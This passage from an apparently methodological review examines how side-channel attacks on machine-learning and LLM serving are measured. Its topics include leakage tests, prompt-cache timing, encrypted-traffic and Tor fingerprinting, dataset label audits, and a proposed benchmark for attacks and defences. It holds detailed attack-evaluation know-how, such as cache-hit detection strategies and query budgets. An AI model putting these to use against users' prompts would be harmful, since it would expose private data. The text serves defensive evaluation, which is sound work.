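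Power analysis of embedded models needs physical access to the device. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) measured the power consumption of two small processors to infer whether an input had been in a model's training data. Their attack achieved an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.907.

### Testing for leakage without an attack

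An attack can fail because there is no leak or because the attack is poor. Hardware engineers therefore often start with leakage detection, which checks only whether measurements change with the secret. The usual method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) compares it with a more sensitive test.

In TVLA, an engineer collects two groups of traces. One group might use a fixed input and the other random inputs, or each might use a different fixed input. At every point in time, the engineer compares the averages with Welch's t-test. For n traces in each group,

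$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \bar{y}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_x^2}{n} + \dfrac{s_y^2}{n}}},$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages and s<sub>x</sub> and s<sub>y</sub> are the standard deviations. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. With many traces and no leak, one such comparison would cross the threshold by chance about 6.8 times in a million.

The t-test detects only differences in the average. Suppose an operation always takes about 10 milliseconds for one secret, but takes about 9 or 11 milliseconds, equally often, for another. Both averages are 10, so the t-test can't distinguish the two secrets however many traces the engineer collects, even though an attacker could do so with a single precise measurement.

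Mikulec and colleagues propose the Anderson–Darling test, which also responds to differences in spread and shape. It sorts all 2n measurements from both groups together. If M<sub>i</sub> is the number of measurements from the first group among the i smallest, the statistic simplifies to

$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1} \frac{(2M_i - i)^2}{i(2n-i)}.$$

When the groups have the same distribution, about half of the i smallest values come from each, and A² averages 1. A threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm rate per comparison as 4.5 does for the t-test.

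They tried both the t-test and the Anderson–Darling test on power traces from a microcontroller that computes one neuron of a digit-recognition network. As a defence, the microcontroller performs the neuron's 784 multiplications in a new random order each time. With 25,000 traces per group, the t-test found no leak in the case they present in detail, while the Anderson–Darling test crossed its detection threshold at three points in time.

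Those three points are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers tested 108,300 points in each trace. At 6.8 false alarms per million tests, chance would produce an average of 0.74 false alarms per analysis. Other results are stronger evidence of a real leak. Once each group had about 20,000 traces, the Anderson–Darling statistic stayed above its threshold in all four settings tested. The researchers also used each test's two strongest points to attack one of the model's weights. The correct exponent, which gives the weight's rough size, eventually ranked first with the Anderson–Darling points but not with the t-test points. However, their assumptions left only 14 possible exponents, so a random ranking would put the correct one first about 7% of the time.

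### A detectable leak may be useless to an attacker

Suppose a secret changes an operation's average time by 0.01 milliseconds, and the ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. With n measurements in each group, the expected t value is

$$t \approx \frac{0.01}{1}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

It reaches 4.5 when n = 2 × (4.5 / 0.01)<sup>2</sup> = 405,000. An engineer who collects somewhat more than that will almost certainly find the leak.

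An attacker with a single measurement can do little better than guess. The best strategy is to choose whichever average is closer. If the variation follows a normal distribution, this is correct with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.01}{2 \times 1}\right) = \Phi(0.005) \approx 50.2\%,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker's advantage is only 0.004. With k independent measurements of the same secret, the probability rises to Φ(0.005√k), so 95% accuracy takes about 108,000 measurements.

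The same calculation works for the effect sizes that Abu Bakar measured on a vLLM server.

| Difference divided by variation | Setting | Samples per group for t = 4.5 | Accuracy from one measurement | Measurements for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Example above | 405,000 | 50.2% | About 108,000 |
| 0.21 | vLLM with background requests | 919 | 54.2% | 246 |
| 0.78 | vLLM with normal users only | 67 | 65.2% | 18 |

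All three leaks would pass the TVLA threshold with enough data, but their practical value depends on whether the attacker can repeat the measurement. A model's weights stay the same, so the attack on AMX could average timings over 50 minutes. A test of a shared prompt cache is harder to repeat because the attacker's first request puts the text into the cache.

An attacker can also use weak signals without repeating measurements if the signals concern related secrets. In *Detokenization Leaks*, the attacker observes each token only once and can rarely identify it from that observation alone, but can often recover the meaning of a whole answer. Accuracy on a single measurement may therefore understate the risk, just as a significant t-test may overstate it.

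### Repeatable measurements on confidential virtual machines

Research groups usually build their own recording tools, which makes their results difficult to reproduce. SNPeek is an open-source toolkit for measuring leakage from AMD's confidential virtual machines on ordinary production hardware. It records which memory pages and parts of the cache a program uses, and can also record changes in the encrypted memory and performance counters, which count events inside the processor. Filters limit the recording to the relevant part of the program, and ready-made statistical tests and machine-learning models estimate how much the recordings reveal.

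Zhang and colleagues score an attack by how much it improves the chance of a correct guess over the best guess without traces. If 30% of website visits go to one site, an attacker can name a person's last visit 30% of the time by always choosing that site. An attack that is right 35% of the time therefore scores only 0.05. For two equally likely secrets, this score is half the advantage that Sun and Xiao report, so a reader has to double it before comparing the two.

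They tested three privacy applications:

- In a private database lookup, a method intended to hide which entry a user reads still leaked through encrypted memory. AMD's encryption always turns the same content at the same address into the same scrambled data, so the host can notice when a value changes or returns.
- In software that finds common entries among many people's private data, the program's behaviour depended on the data and exposed individuals' contributions.
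- In a system that runs customers' own functions on private data, a malicious function could send information to the host at 497 kilobits per second or more.

The last figure is for a covert channel, in which a program inside the virtual machine deliberately signals to a receiver outside. It isn't comparable with the 77 bits per hour that Dizani and colleagues report for AMX, where the victim doesn't cooperate. The toolkit also helped the researchers develop and check defences with lower overhead, and the maintainers of all three projects acknowledged the problem. None of these applications serves a machine-learning model, so the results don't show how much an engine such as vLLM would leak in the same environment.

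### Why results transfer poorly between chips and drivers

A classifier trained on hardware traces learns patterns specific to one system, and even restarting that system can make the classifier useless. For example, Hugging Face's lookup library can arrange its table differently in memory each time it starts. An attacker would then have to learn its cache patterns again.

Kim and colleagues had to adjust their measuring program for each GPU. Their F1 scores were similar on three generations of hardware, which is good evidence that the leak is widespread. But they don't report training a classifier on one GPU and using it on another. They also used a different driver (released in 2021, 2023 and 2025) on each GPU, so they can't separate the effects of chip and driver.

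Driver updates can close a leak. Nvidia restricted its GPU performance counters to privileged users after researchers used them to spy on other programs. Another group later got around the restriction by installing an older driver in a virtual machine. The same GPU could therefore pass or fail a test depending on which driver is installed.

New chips can remove one leak and introduce another. Dizani and colleagues found that AMX lacks the floating-point timing differences that earlier attacks on neural networks exploited, but runs faster on zeros. This timing leak persisted under two firmware versions and many power settings, though they tested only one processor model. AMD plans to hide encrypted memory from the host on its Zen 5 processors, which would block the route that exposed the database lookup. Intel's design already denies the host access to encrypted memory.

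Zhang and colleagues expect many of their attacks to work on other vendors' chips with minimal changes. That is plausible for leaks through memory pages and caches, since all three vendors leave these channels open. An attack's accuracy is less likely to carry over, because it depends on cache sizes, timing and background activity. Separating the effects of the driver and the GPU would require testing several drivers on one GPU, then one of those drivers on several GPUs. Each test would train a classifier on one combination and try it on the others.

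## What reviews of past evaluations found

Research on leakage from language-model services is a few years old. Researchers have attacked processors and encrypted web traffic for much longer, and some have reviewed how earlier studies tested those attacks. They found problems that also appear in work on language models, such as incompatible definitions of success and test data that differs from real use.

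### A review of 83 papers on hardware attacks

Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on microarchitectural attacks, which exploit the internal parts of a chip, such as its caches. The papers appeared between 2014 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four leading computer architecture conferences. The reviewers searched the proceedings and found 114 papers that evaluated a side channel or covert channel, then excluded those mainly about breaking one particular piece of cryptographic software and those only about speculative-execution attacks such as Spectre.

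One researcher read each paper and recorded its targets, metrics, comparisons and published code. A second checked the record against the paper, and the group discussed any disagreements. Nobody assessed their own work. The reviewers judged each paper by its own claims, so they didn't mark down a paper about a feature of Apple's M1 chip for testing only that chip. When the evidence was unclear, they chose the more lenient reading.

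They looked for 19 flaws in three groups:

- seven omissions, such as giving no error rate or not testing the attack under noise
- four kinds of improper comparison, such as comparing speeds measured on different hardware
- eight kinds of missing information, such as the software version or the number of samples

A paper has a full flaw if it clearly fails a requirement, and a partial flaw if the information is incomplete or unclear. The 83 papers averaged 5.72 flaws each (about 3.5 full and 2.2 partial), and 77 of them (92.8%) had at least one full flaw. The table shows eight of the 19 flaws.

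| Flaw | Papers it could apply to | Full flaw | Partial flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair comparison with earlier work | 52 | 35 (67.3%) | 2 (3.8%) |
| No code or other material | 83 | 41 (49.4%) | 20 (24.1%) |
| No test of noise | 81 | 30 (37.0%) | 21 (25.9%) |
| No comparison with earlier work | 81 | 29 (35.8%) | 27 (33.3%) |
| No number of samples | 70 | 15 (21.4%) | 15 (21.4%) |
| Only one platform tested | 82 | 17 (20.7%) | 0 |
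| No explanation of how errors were counted | 68 | 11 (16.2%) | 11 (16.2%) |
| Missing details of the classifier | 25 | 2 (8.0%) | 11 (44.0%) |

Of the 83 papers, 52 compared their attack with earlier ones (first row). The reviewers judged 35 of these comparisons unfair and could not decide about two, so at most 17 papers made a fair comparison. More than half of the papers that trained a classifier left out details needed to rebuild it (last row), which matters for fingerprinting.

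These counts show how well the papers tested and reported their attacks, but not how many of the results were wrong. The reviewers looked through the published code without running it. The second reader saw the first reader's answers, so their judgements weren't independent. Another group of reviewers would probably agree on which papers lack code, but might use a different standard for what makes a comparison unfair.

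Of the 83 papers that Fayolle and colleagues reviewed, 73 tested attacks on processors and only nine tested discrete GPUs, the separate graphics cards that run most large models. The review did not cover language-model serving, so its lessons for serving are by analogy. The analogy is close for prompt-cache attacks, where "success" meant recovering one token in one paper and a whole prompt in another.

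### Why similar numbers may not be comparable

Many hardware papers rate an attack by the speed of a covert channel between two cooperating programs. Fayolle and colleagues argue that raw speeds from different papers can't be compared. One channel, designed for the cloud, sent tens of kilobytes per second with strong error correction and no observed errors. Another might send raw bits faster on a quiet laboratory machine but get 20% of them wrong.

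Information theory can correct for part of this difference. If a channel sends B bits per second and flips each bit independently with probability e, it can carry at most

$$B\,[1 - h_2(e)]$$

bits per second reliably, where h<sub>2</sub>(e) is the uncertainty about whether a given bit is wrong. At an error rate of 20%, h<sub>2</sub> is 0.72, so a channel that sends 100 kilobits per second carries at most 28. An error-free channel at 40 kilobits per second is better, although its raw speed is less than half as high. No such formula corrects for a different processor, cache size or level of background activity. For those, researchers have to run both attacks on the same machine.

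"Error rate" also has several definitions. Suppose a program sends the bits 01010101, and the receiver misses the first bit and picks up a stray 0 at the end, recording 10101010. The Hamming distance counts the positions where the two sequences differ, which gives eight errors, a rate of 100%. The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, which gives two errors, a rate of 25%. If the program then corrects the errors, a paper could report 0%. A paper therefore has to state how it counted errors and whether it corrected them first.

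### What the reviewers recommend

Fayolle and colleagues advise researchers to rerun earlier attacks under the same conditions as their own, or to say that the comparison is limited. They also ask researchers to provide documented code, test under noise and on several platforms, and report exact software versions, sample numbers and error calculations. Conferences could help by standardising artifact evaluation, in which independent reviewers check a paper's code and data. The share of papers without code fell as conferences introduced these checks, though more than half of the architecture papers still published no code.

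Their most debatable recommendation is to describe an attack by its resolution. Spatial resolution is the smallest unit the attacker can distinguish, such as one line of a cache, and temporal resolution is how often the attacker can take a measurement. Recovering a key from an old, vulnerable encryption program shows only that the resolution was good enough for that target. By contrast, Rauscher and colleagues (2025) tested different cache attacks on the same tasks, such as detecting keystrokes.

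For a prompt cache, spatial resolution could be the smallest number of cached tokens an attacker can detect. This measure would help compare signals but would miss much of what makes an attack succeed. For example, training OptiLeak's guessing model made the attack far more successful without changing the cache's signal. Testing attacks on a common task would capture that improvement.

### How datasets label encrypted traffic

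Comparing classifiers on a shared set of recordings is only useful if the labels mean what researchers think they mean. In *SoK*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited the labels of 14 public datasets of encrypted traffic, which cover subjects such as web browsing, mobile apps and malware, but not language models.

For each dataset, Huang and Yang traced what evidence the labels were based on and how the builders had attached it to each flow (the packets of one connection). They then compared the labels with the tasks published papers had used them for. In 8 of 23 combinations of dataset and task, the labels described something other than what the task was meant to identify. For example, the labels in CSTNET-TLS1.3 record the server at the other end of a connection. The paper that introduced the dataset treated them as application names, and later papers treated them as website names.

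Six of the datasets copy one label onto every connection in a session, which the audit calls coarse inheritance. Loading a news site, for example, may also open connections to advertising and video servers, which would all get the news site's label. Agent traffic has a similar problem. In ANT, the label "malicious" describes a whole episode, so a classifier that examines single connections may learn to treat an ordinary download as malicious.

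Some datasets instead keep only connections whose label can be read from the traffic itself, usually from the server name that a browser sends unencrypted at the start. Huang and Yang call this overstrict filtering. It can make an attacker look weaker than a real one, because a real attacker would also see the discarded connections. None of the 14 datasets includes enough information to calculate how many connections its builders left out.

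### How much the labels limit accuracy

Huang and Yang grouped flows that look identical to a classifier. Two flows belong to the same group if they use the same protocol, have the same number of packets, and match in the sizes and directions of their first 20 packets. A classifier that sees only these features has to give every flow in a group the same label. Its balanced accuracy can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \max_c \frac{n_{k,c}}{n_c},$$

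where C is the number of classes, n<sub>k,c</sub> is the number of flows in group k with label c, and n<sub>c</sub> is the total number with that label.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 flows from each of two websites. Forty flows from each site are identical short connections, and the other 60 are unique. A classifier can label all the unique flows correctly, but only one site's share of the identical ones. Its accuracy is therefore at most (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 2, or 80%.

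| Dataset | How flows get their labels | Classes | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | Evidence for each connection | 120 | 99.95% |
| CipherSpectrum | Evidence for each connection | 41 | 99.8% |
| MIRAGE-2019 | Evidence for each connection | 20 | 89.6% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Copied from a session | 20 | 75.9% |
| ISCXVPN2016, application labels | Copied from a session | 16 | 56.0% |

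The table does not prove that copied labels cause the lower limits, because some tasks are harder than others. Huang and Yang tested this more directly on 73,373 CipherSpectrum connections that went to servers other than the site the browser was visiting. When they labelled each connection with the server's own name instead of the visited site, the share of connections in groups with conflicting labels fell from 11.4% to 0.5%. Yet the highest possible balanced accuracy rose only from 96.7% to 99.8%, so the choice of label made little difference to the limit in this dataset.

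Two different sites can produce identical traffic, so a conflict doesn't mean that a label is wrong. The limit applies to classifiers that ignore timing, but adding rough timings raised the limit by at most 6.2 percentage points on the public datasets. Actual accuracy can be much lower than the limit. On ISCXVPN2016, two simple classifiers reached only 26.7% and 36.7%.

### Shortcuts and discarded connections

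A classifier can also score well on the same dataset, ISCXVPN2016, without learning traffic patterns. Adding network addresses and port numbers to the other header fields raised the limit from 61.4% to 95.9%. About 91% of the flows also contained an unencrypted protocol, so a classifier that sees the packet contents may not be classifying encrypted traffic. In CipherSpectrum, the server name alone predicted the label with 95.1% balanced accuracy, because the builders had taken the labels from the server names. Prompt length could be a similar shortcut in Pouryousef and colleagues' data.

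The calculated limit can help expose shortcuts. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported 98.7% accuracy on ISCXVPN2016 using packet headers without network addresses. Huang and Yang rebuilt most of that test set and calculated a limit of 90.4% for the features they could account for. The headers also contained TCP sequence numbers, which count the data sent over a connection. Packets from one connection have similar numbers, so the classifier could probably recognise connections that appeared in both training and test data.

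Huang and Yang recorded 888 automated browsing sessions on 31 websites to measure the effect of overstrict filtering. Only 25% of the 85,732 connections revealed a server name, although most of the others were address lookups or failed connections. A classifier choosing among 119 servers was 44.2% accurate when it used only the connection's own traffic and 64.7% accurate when it also used information about neighbouring connections.

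Much of this gain seems to have come from the sizes of address lookups, which vary with the length of the site's name. But an observer can read the name directly in an unencrypted lookup, so the result would matter more where lookups are encrypted without padding, which the study did not test. The recordings also came from one browser on one cloud server during two hours of one day, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

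### From laboratory traffic to real Tor users

In website fingerprinting, an attacker tries to identify the site behind encrypted traffic. Much of the research concerns Tor, which sends traffic through three relays so that no single relay can link a user to the site they visit. The attacker watches the connection between the user and the first relay. The site's name isn't visible there, so most researchers have trained and tested their classifiers on visits made by an automated browser.

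In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) instead used real visits, collected at an exit relay. This is the last of the three relays and can see the site's domain but not the user. For each visit, their classifier predicted the site and then learned from the correct answer, so it could keep up as websites changed. Its accuracy exceeded 95% for five popular sites, but was below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100.

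Cherubin and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could pick out visits to sets of five sites from all the relay's traffic. Classifiers trained on real visits had an average precision of 0.52 for the best set and as low as 0.02 for others. For the best set, a classifier trained only on automated visits scored 0.03. The automated browser had loaded each page only ten times, while the real data included at least 100 visits to each of the five sites, so the gap may partly reflect the amount of training data. Nobody can repeat the analysis on the same data, because the team kept no recordings and destroyed their models to protect users.

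Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) built a reusable dataset called GTT23, described in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*. Over 13 weeks in 2023, they recorded 13.9 million circuits at eight exit relays. A circuit is a path through three relays, and Tor's browser normally uses a separate one for each website. To protect users, they randomly discarded 80 to 98% of circuits, replaced site names with scrambled labels and deleted the key. The dataset's record, *GTT23* (2024), lists the files as restricted, but researchers can request access.

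The real traffic differed greatly from laboratory traffic. Half of the circuits carried no more than about 10.5 kilobytes, while over 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes, so most circuits probably did not carry a complete page. Visits to the same site also varied widely. For more than half of the sites with at least two circuits, the standard deviation of circuit length was greater than the average.

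Jansen and colleagues compared GTT23 with two automated datasets that include several pages from each site. One of them, BigEnough, comes from Mathews, Holland and colleagues' 2023 review of website-fingerprinting defences.

| Dataset | Traces | Visitors | Median share of traces per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTT23 | 13.9 million | Real users | 0.05% |
| BigEnough | 38,000 | Automated browser | 1% |
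| GoodEnough | 20,000 | Automated browser | 0.4% |

The shares in the last column count only longer traces from sites with at least 30 such traces. A typical site was 20 times rarer in GTT23 than in BigEnough, so an attacker looking for it would need a false-alarm rate about 20 times lower for the same precision. A defence tested on BigEnough therefore probably faces a stronger attack than it would on the real network. That makes BigEnough a cautious test of whether a defence works, but it is not a good way to estimate how much protection real users need.

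GTT23's traces come from the exit relay, but a real attacker observes the user's side of the network. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) reports that researchers first estimated that this mismatch lowers accuracy by 5 to 18%, and later put the loss at 17% in the median case and 93% in the worst. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) adds that timings in GTT23 are less stable than in laboratory data and that the traces can't be used to study individual users.

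A newer study, *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026), reaches a less reassuring conclusion about Tor. The researchers tested attacks from a guard relay, the first of the three relays in a Tor circuit, where a real attacker could be. A post on the Tor Project's forum, *Paper on success of website fingerprinting attacks against Tor*, reports about 95% precision and 92% recall when 9% of visits were to monitored sites. If only 1% were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 66%.

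The background traffic in this test came from real users, but Shadbeh and colleagues generated the visits to monitored sites themselves. A classifier could therefore have learned to tell their visits from real users' visits, which would make the attack look more accurate than it is. Testing the classifier on visits to unmonitored sites made with the same software would show how much this matters.

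## What a shared benchmark has to fix

The dataset from Pouryousef and colleagues covers only on-path observers. Co-tenants choose which requests to send, so recordings can't fully replace a live server for them. A benchmark for both kinds of attacker needs a written specification as well as data.

Fayolle and colleagues link each of the 19 flaws they list to the harm it does. For example, a missing software version makes an experiment hard to reproduce, and an unfair comparison can make an attack look better when the advantage came from a faster processor. A specification can similarly link each requirement to a known error it prevents.

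### Threat model

The specification should state where the observer records data and what is visible there. Otherwise readers may compare a study in which the observer can see network addresses with one in which they are hidden. The specification should also state the attacker's privileges, so that readers do not take a result for someone who controls the whole machine as evidence of a risk from ordinary customers.

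Sun and Xiao recommend that tests of shared caches include every later request from the attacker's accounts and let the attacker spread requests over several accounts. Otherwise, a defence can pass by moving the leak from one response to another.

An attacker who knows the victim's field or prompt template can often guess part of the secret without any side channel. Researchers should therefore run the same attack without the timings or packet sizes as a baseline, and count only the improvement over it as leakage. NetEcho reports a 95% success rate without such a baseline.

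A query budget has to limit bursts as well as totals. Sun and Xiao allow the attacker at most

$$b + rt$$

requests in any period of t seconds, where b is the allowed burst and r is the long-run rate. They limit input tokens in the same way and also cap the number of unfinished requests. A limit of 3,000 requests per minute could otherwise mean 3,000 at once or 50 each second, which may allow very different attacks.

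The budget should also count candidates, requests and tokens separately. In Sun and Xiao's tests under load, checking one candidate took 20 to 176 requests and about 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens. Reporting that check as "one query" would greatly understate the traffic the attack needs.

### Data

Adding prompts usually provides more evidence than repeating the same ones. If repetitions of a prompt have a similarity of 0.5, the 6,000 traces per model from Pouryousef and colleagues provide about as much evidence as 119 independent traces. Recording 600 prompts ten times each, instead of 60 prompts 100 times each, would raise that number to about 1,091. Some repetitions are still necessary to show how much the answers vary.

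Test prompts should be new to the classifier, and so should the prompts that researchers use to tune it. McDonald and Bar Or held back 20 phrasings for testing but divided the remaining traces at random between training and validation, so they tuned their classifiers partly on phrasings also used in training. They also tried nine combinations of classifier and traffic features for each model and reported the one with the best test score, which can inflate the result.

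Testing only one classifier can understate how much information leaks. For Llama 4 Scout, one of McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers scored 97.6% with packet sizes and times, while another scored 68.5%. A benchmark should require several classifiers, choose among them using validation prompts, and use the test prompts only once.

Background traffic should include questions close to the target topic, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognising only the broader subject. It must also include enough unrelated traffic to support any claim about false alarms.

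Label checks matter as much for caches as for network traffic. Sun and Xiao found that at three-quarters of capacity, 26 to 32% of intended hits were misses when the cache was 94% full, because the engine had already discarded the victim's text, compared with 2 to 11% when the cache was a little over half full. The engine's log shows whether an attack failed to read a signal or there was no signal to read. The main score should still include both cases, since a real attacker would face both.

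Real conversations would make the best background traffic, but publishing them would expose the people who wrote them. Even with the text removed, packet sizes and times can reveal it. Public traces should come from prompts written or licensed for research, or from users who have agreed to the release. A provider could also test classifiers on its own traffic and publish only the scores, if its users' consent covers that.

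Request times and lengths, such as those in the Azure record that Sun and Xiao replayed, are enough to reproduce a realistic server load. But they don't include the overlap between customers' prompts, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a shared cache would be useful.

### System

| What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model, number format and randomness of answers | Treating a change in the answers as a change in the attack |
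| Engine version | Comparing different schedulers under one product name |
| Tokens per step and order of service | Assuming that a hit of the same length always has the same effect |
| Cache block size, retention and sharing | Crediting a defence when the engine had discarded the text |
| GPU, driver and number of servers | Attributing a hardware difference to an attack or defence |
| Network path and recording point | Applying clean local timings to an internet connection |
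| Load, in requests per second and as a share of capacity | Comparing a quiet server with a crowded one |

Sun and Xiao list default step budgets ranging from 768 tokens for DeepSpeed-FastGen to as many as 16,384 for vLLM on GPUs with a lot of memory. A cache hit of 1,024 tokens therefore saves more than a full step on DeepSpeed-FastGen but only a sixteenth of a step on vLLM with the largest budget.

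The same request rate doesn't guarantee a comparable load. When Sun and Xiao tested SGLang at a request rate equal to half of vLLM's capacity, SGLang was closer to its own limit and its memory was nearly full. Only 3 to 17% of the intended hits occurred. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that SGLang resists the attack better.

Outsiders can't fill in most of these fields for a commercial service, so they should mark those as unknown and record the date, region, account type and model name. Researchers can then compare traffic collected at the same time without assuming that the service stayed the same afterwards.

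### Metrics

Sun and Xiao's advantage of 0.98 is the same as 99% accuracy on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer. It may look better than the 95.67% that Pouryousef and colleagues report for ten models. If each of C classes has the same number of test traces, accuracy can be converted to an average advantage:

$$\text{average advantage} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}.$$

This is the average advantage for the question "Is it this class or one of the others?" The ten-model result becomes 0.952, slightly below 0.98.

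Measuring in bits reverses the ranking of the two attacks. A yes-or-no test that is 99% accurate for both answers gives the attacker 0.92 bits, while the ten-model predictions give at least 2.93 bits by Fano's inequality. Neither ranking shows which attack is more dangerous, because the first reveals whether someone sent a particular text and the second reveals which model answered.

Each metric suits a particular question:

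| Metric | When to use it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Choosing among known classes | Number of classes and guessing baseline |
| Advantage | One yes-or-no inference | True-positive and false-positive rates |
| Precision at a given recall | Finding rare targets in real traffic | Base rate and number of unrelated traces |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Comparing classifiers on the same data | Share of targets in the data |
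| Area under the ROC curve | Comparing how well attacks separate two groups | Performance at a usable false-alarm rate |
| Bits of leakage | Comparing signals about the same secret | Assumed class frequencies and estimation method |
| Attack success rate within N queries | Recovering a secret from a list | Size of the list and definition of a query |

Advantage alone can hide a large practical difference. Suppose one attack finds 90% of targets with no false alarms, and another finds all of them but wrongly flags 10% of non-targets. Both have an advantage of 0.90. If one case in 1,000 is a target, every alarm from the first attack is correct, but only about 1% of alarms from the second are.

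A high advantage also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can recover a secret. Suppose a cache test detects 99% of hits and wrongly flags 1% of misses. An attacker checks 467 equally likely candidates in random order and stops at the first positive result. If M is the number of candidates, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the success rate within N tests is

$$\frac{t\,[1-(1-f)^N]}{Mf}.$$

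With N = M = 467, this is only 21%, even though the advantage is 0.98. The attacker usually reaches a false alarm before the right candidate. Retesting positive results would help, but the first test may have put the candidate into the cache.

The area under the ROC curve needs similar care. If hit and miss timings are normally distributed with the same spread, an area of 0.96 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.78.

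Every score also needs a margin of error. With n independent trials in each of two worlds, the 95% margin on the advantage is at most about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}}.$$

The margin of error is 0.25 with 30 trials per world and 0.05 with 768, and it shrinks when the attack is nearly always right. When prompts are repeated, researchers should calculate the margin by resampling whole prompts, because resampling individual traces would make the result look too certain.

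The benchmark should report the requests, tokens, accounts and training data an attack uses. For defences, it should report added delay (for typical and slow requests), lost throughput and extra network traffic. Leakage and overhead should remain separate scores. One defence is clearly better than another only if it improves one score without worsening the other.

### What existing benchmarks offer

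*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng, Kanter and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark that measures how fast systems run machine-learning models. The same program sends requests to every system, in one of four patterns. In the server pattern, requests arrive at random intervals, and the score is the highest rate at which the system still meets a limit on response time. The other three patterns send one request after another, send inputs in groups, or supply all the work at once.

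In MLPerf's closed division, every system has to run an equivalent model and reach a set level of accuracy. Submitters disclose their hardware and software, and other participants can review the results. An open division allows more changes. A leakage benchmark could adopt MLPerf's common request program, disclosure form and two divisions.

A leakage benchmark couldn't adopt MLPerf's rules on caching. MLPerf prohibits systems from storing queries and intermediate results for reuse, and checks this by testing whether repeated inputs run faster than new ones. That check resembles the cache audit by Gu and colleagues. A leakage benchmark has to allow caching and specify how much text the requests share.

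In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Caches' Vulnerability to Timing Attacks*, Deng, Xiong and Szefer (2020) wanted to cover every type of timing attack on processor caches, not only the known ones. They describe an attack as three steps. The first puts part of the cache into a known state, the second may change that state, and the third reveals the change through its timing. They worked through the possible combinations of steps, identified 88 types of vulnerability, and generated 1,094 test programs for them. The suite gives each processor a score, and a lower score means fewer weaknesses.

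A prompt-cache benchmark could start with the four places where Sun and Xiao say the saving from a hit can appear:

- the request that hits
- the requests behind it
- shared state, such as which other texts remain in the cache
- hardware, which may run faster after a short rest

Testing all four would have exposed the weakness of defences that disguise only the first, but the list isn't complete. Sun and Xiao found that, for models that combine two kinds of attention, a request could take 11 to 25 milliseconds longer when another account had cached the same opening, even though the request didn't count as a cache hit.

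A single score for serving systems would be a mistake. Deng and colleagues' score shows how many types of attack work, but a provider also needs to know how well each one works and what it would take to stop it.

### Three results in one record

This table is an illustration of a comparison record, not an existing standard. It covers the main result of each study.

| Field | McDonald and Bar Or | Pouryousef and colleagues | Sun and Xiao |
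|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | On the path | On the path | Co-tenant |
| Question | Is the topic money laundering? | Which of ten models answered? | Has someone sent this text? |
| Prior knowledge | Labelled traces from the service | Labelled traces from all ten models | The text and the engine's settings |
| Requests during the attack | None | None | 20–176 per candidate |
| Test data | 20 new phrasings and unrelated questions | 60 prompts, one trace per model | New text in each trial |
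| Check on new data | Held-out phrasings | Prompt-grouped split | Repeated run with frozen settings |
| Model | 28 commercial models | Ten open models | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Engine | Unknown | Not named | vLLM 0.26 |
| GPU | Unknown | H100 NVL | L40S |
| Network path | Internet | Recorded at the server | Direct to the engine |
| Other users | Unknown | None described | Replayed, up to half of capacity |
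| Metric | Area under precision-recall curve | Balanced accuracy | Advantage |
| Result | 71.2–100% | 95.67% | At least 0.98 |
| Guessing | About 46% | 10% | 0 |

No row has the same entry in all three columns, and the two network studies have little in common except their observer and the lack of attack requests. We can attribute a difference between two results to a particular cause only if everything else is the same, so we can't tell from these headline figures whether network traffic or a shared cache leaks more.

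The record also shows gaps that are easy to miss in a long paper. Pouryousef and colleagues give the exact driver version, 595.71.05, but don't name the engine that served the ten models, so another group with the same GPU could still be unable to reproduce the server.

### A matched experiment

A better comparison would put both observers on the same system. Researchers could run a fixed version of vLLM with one open model behind an encrypted gateway. A recorder outside the gateway would capture the victim's packets, while a co-tenant would time its own requests. Other clients would replay a public workload at the same rate in every condition.

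Both observers would know text A in advance and would have to decide whether the victim sent it. The victim would send A in half of the trials and, in the other half, an equally long text that nobody else uses. Each trial would start with new texts and a cache in the same known state. Researchers would score both observers by advantage.

The on-path observer would need example traffic for A. Researchers should collect it on a separate copy of the server, because sending A to the test server would put it into the cache. They should also run the experiment with answers of both fixed and natural length. Fixed lengths stop the victim's own behaviour from revealing the secret to the co-tenant, but also remove a signal that a real on-path observer could use.

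The expected effects below are predictions, not results:

| Condition | On-path observer | Co-tenant |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Baseline | Baseline |
| Packet padding | Leakage should fall | Little change |
| Token batching | Leakage should fall | Little change, since short answers can carry the signal |
| Cache salting | Some timing signals may change | Leakage should fall to zero |
| Mirage | Delays might mark sensitive text | Leakage through other requests may remain |
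| Padding and salting | Leakage should fall | Leakage should fall to zero |

The Mirage row shows why both observers should be tested in one experiment. An on-path observer who noticed one of Mirage's delays might learn that the user's text was sensitive, even if the delay hid the cache hit from co-tenants. Yan and Zhang tested only co-tenants.

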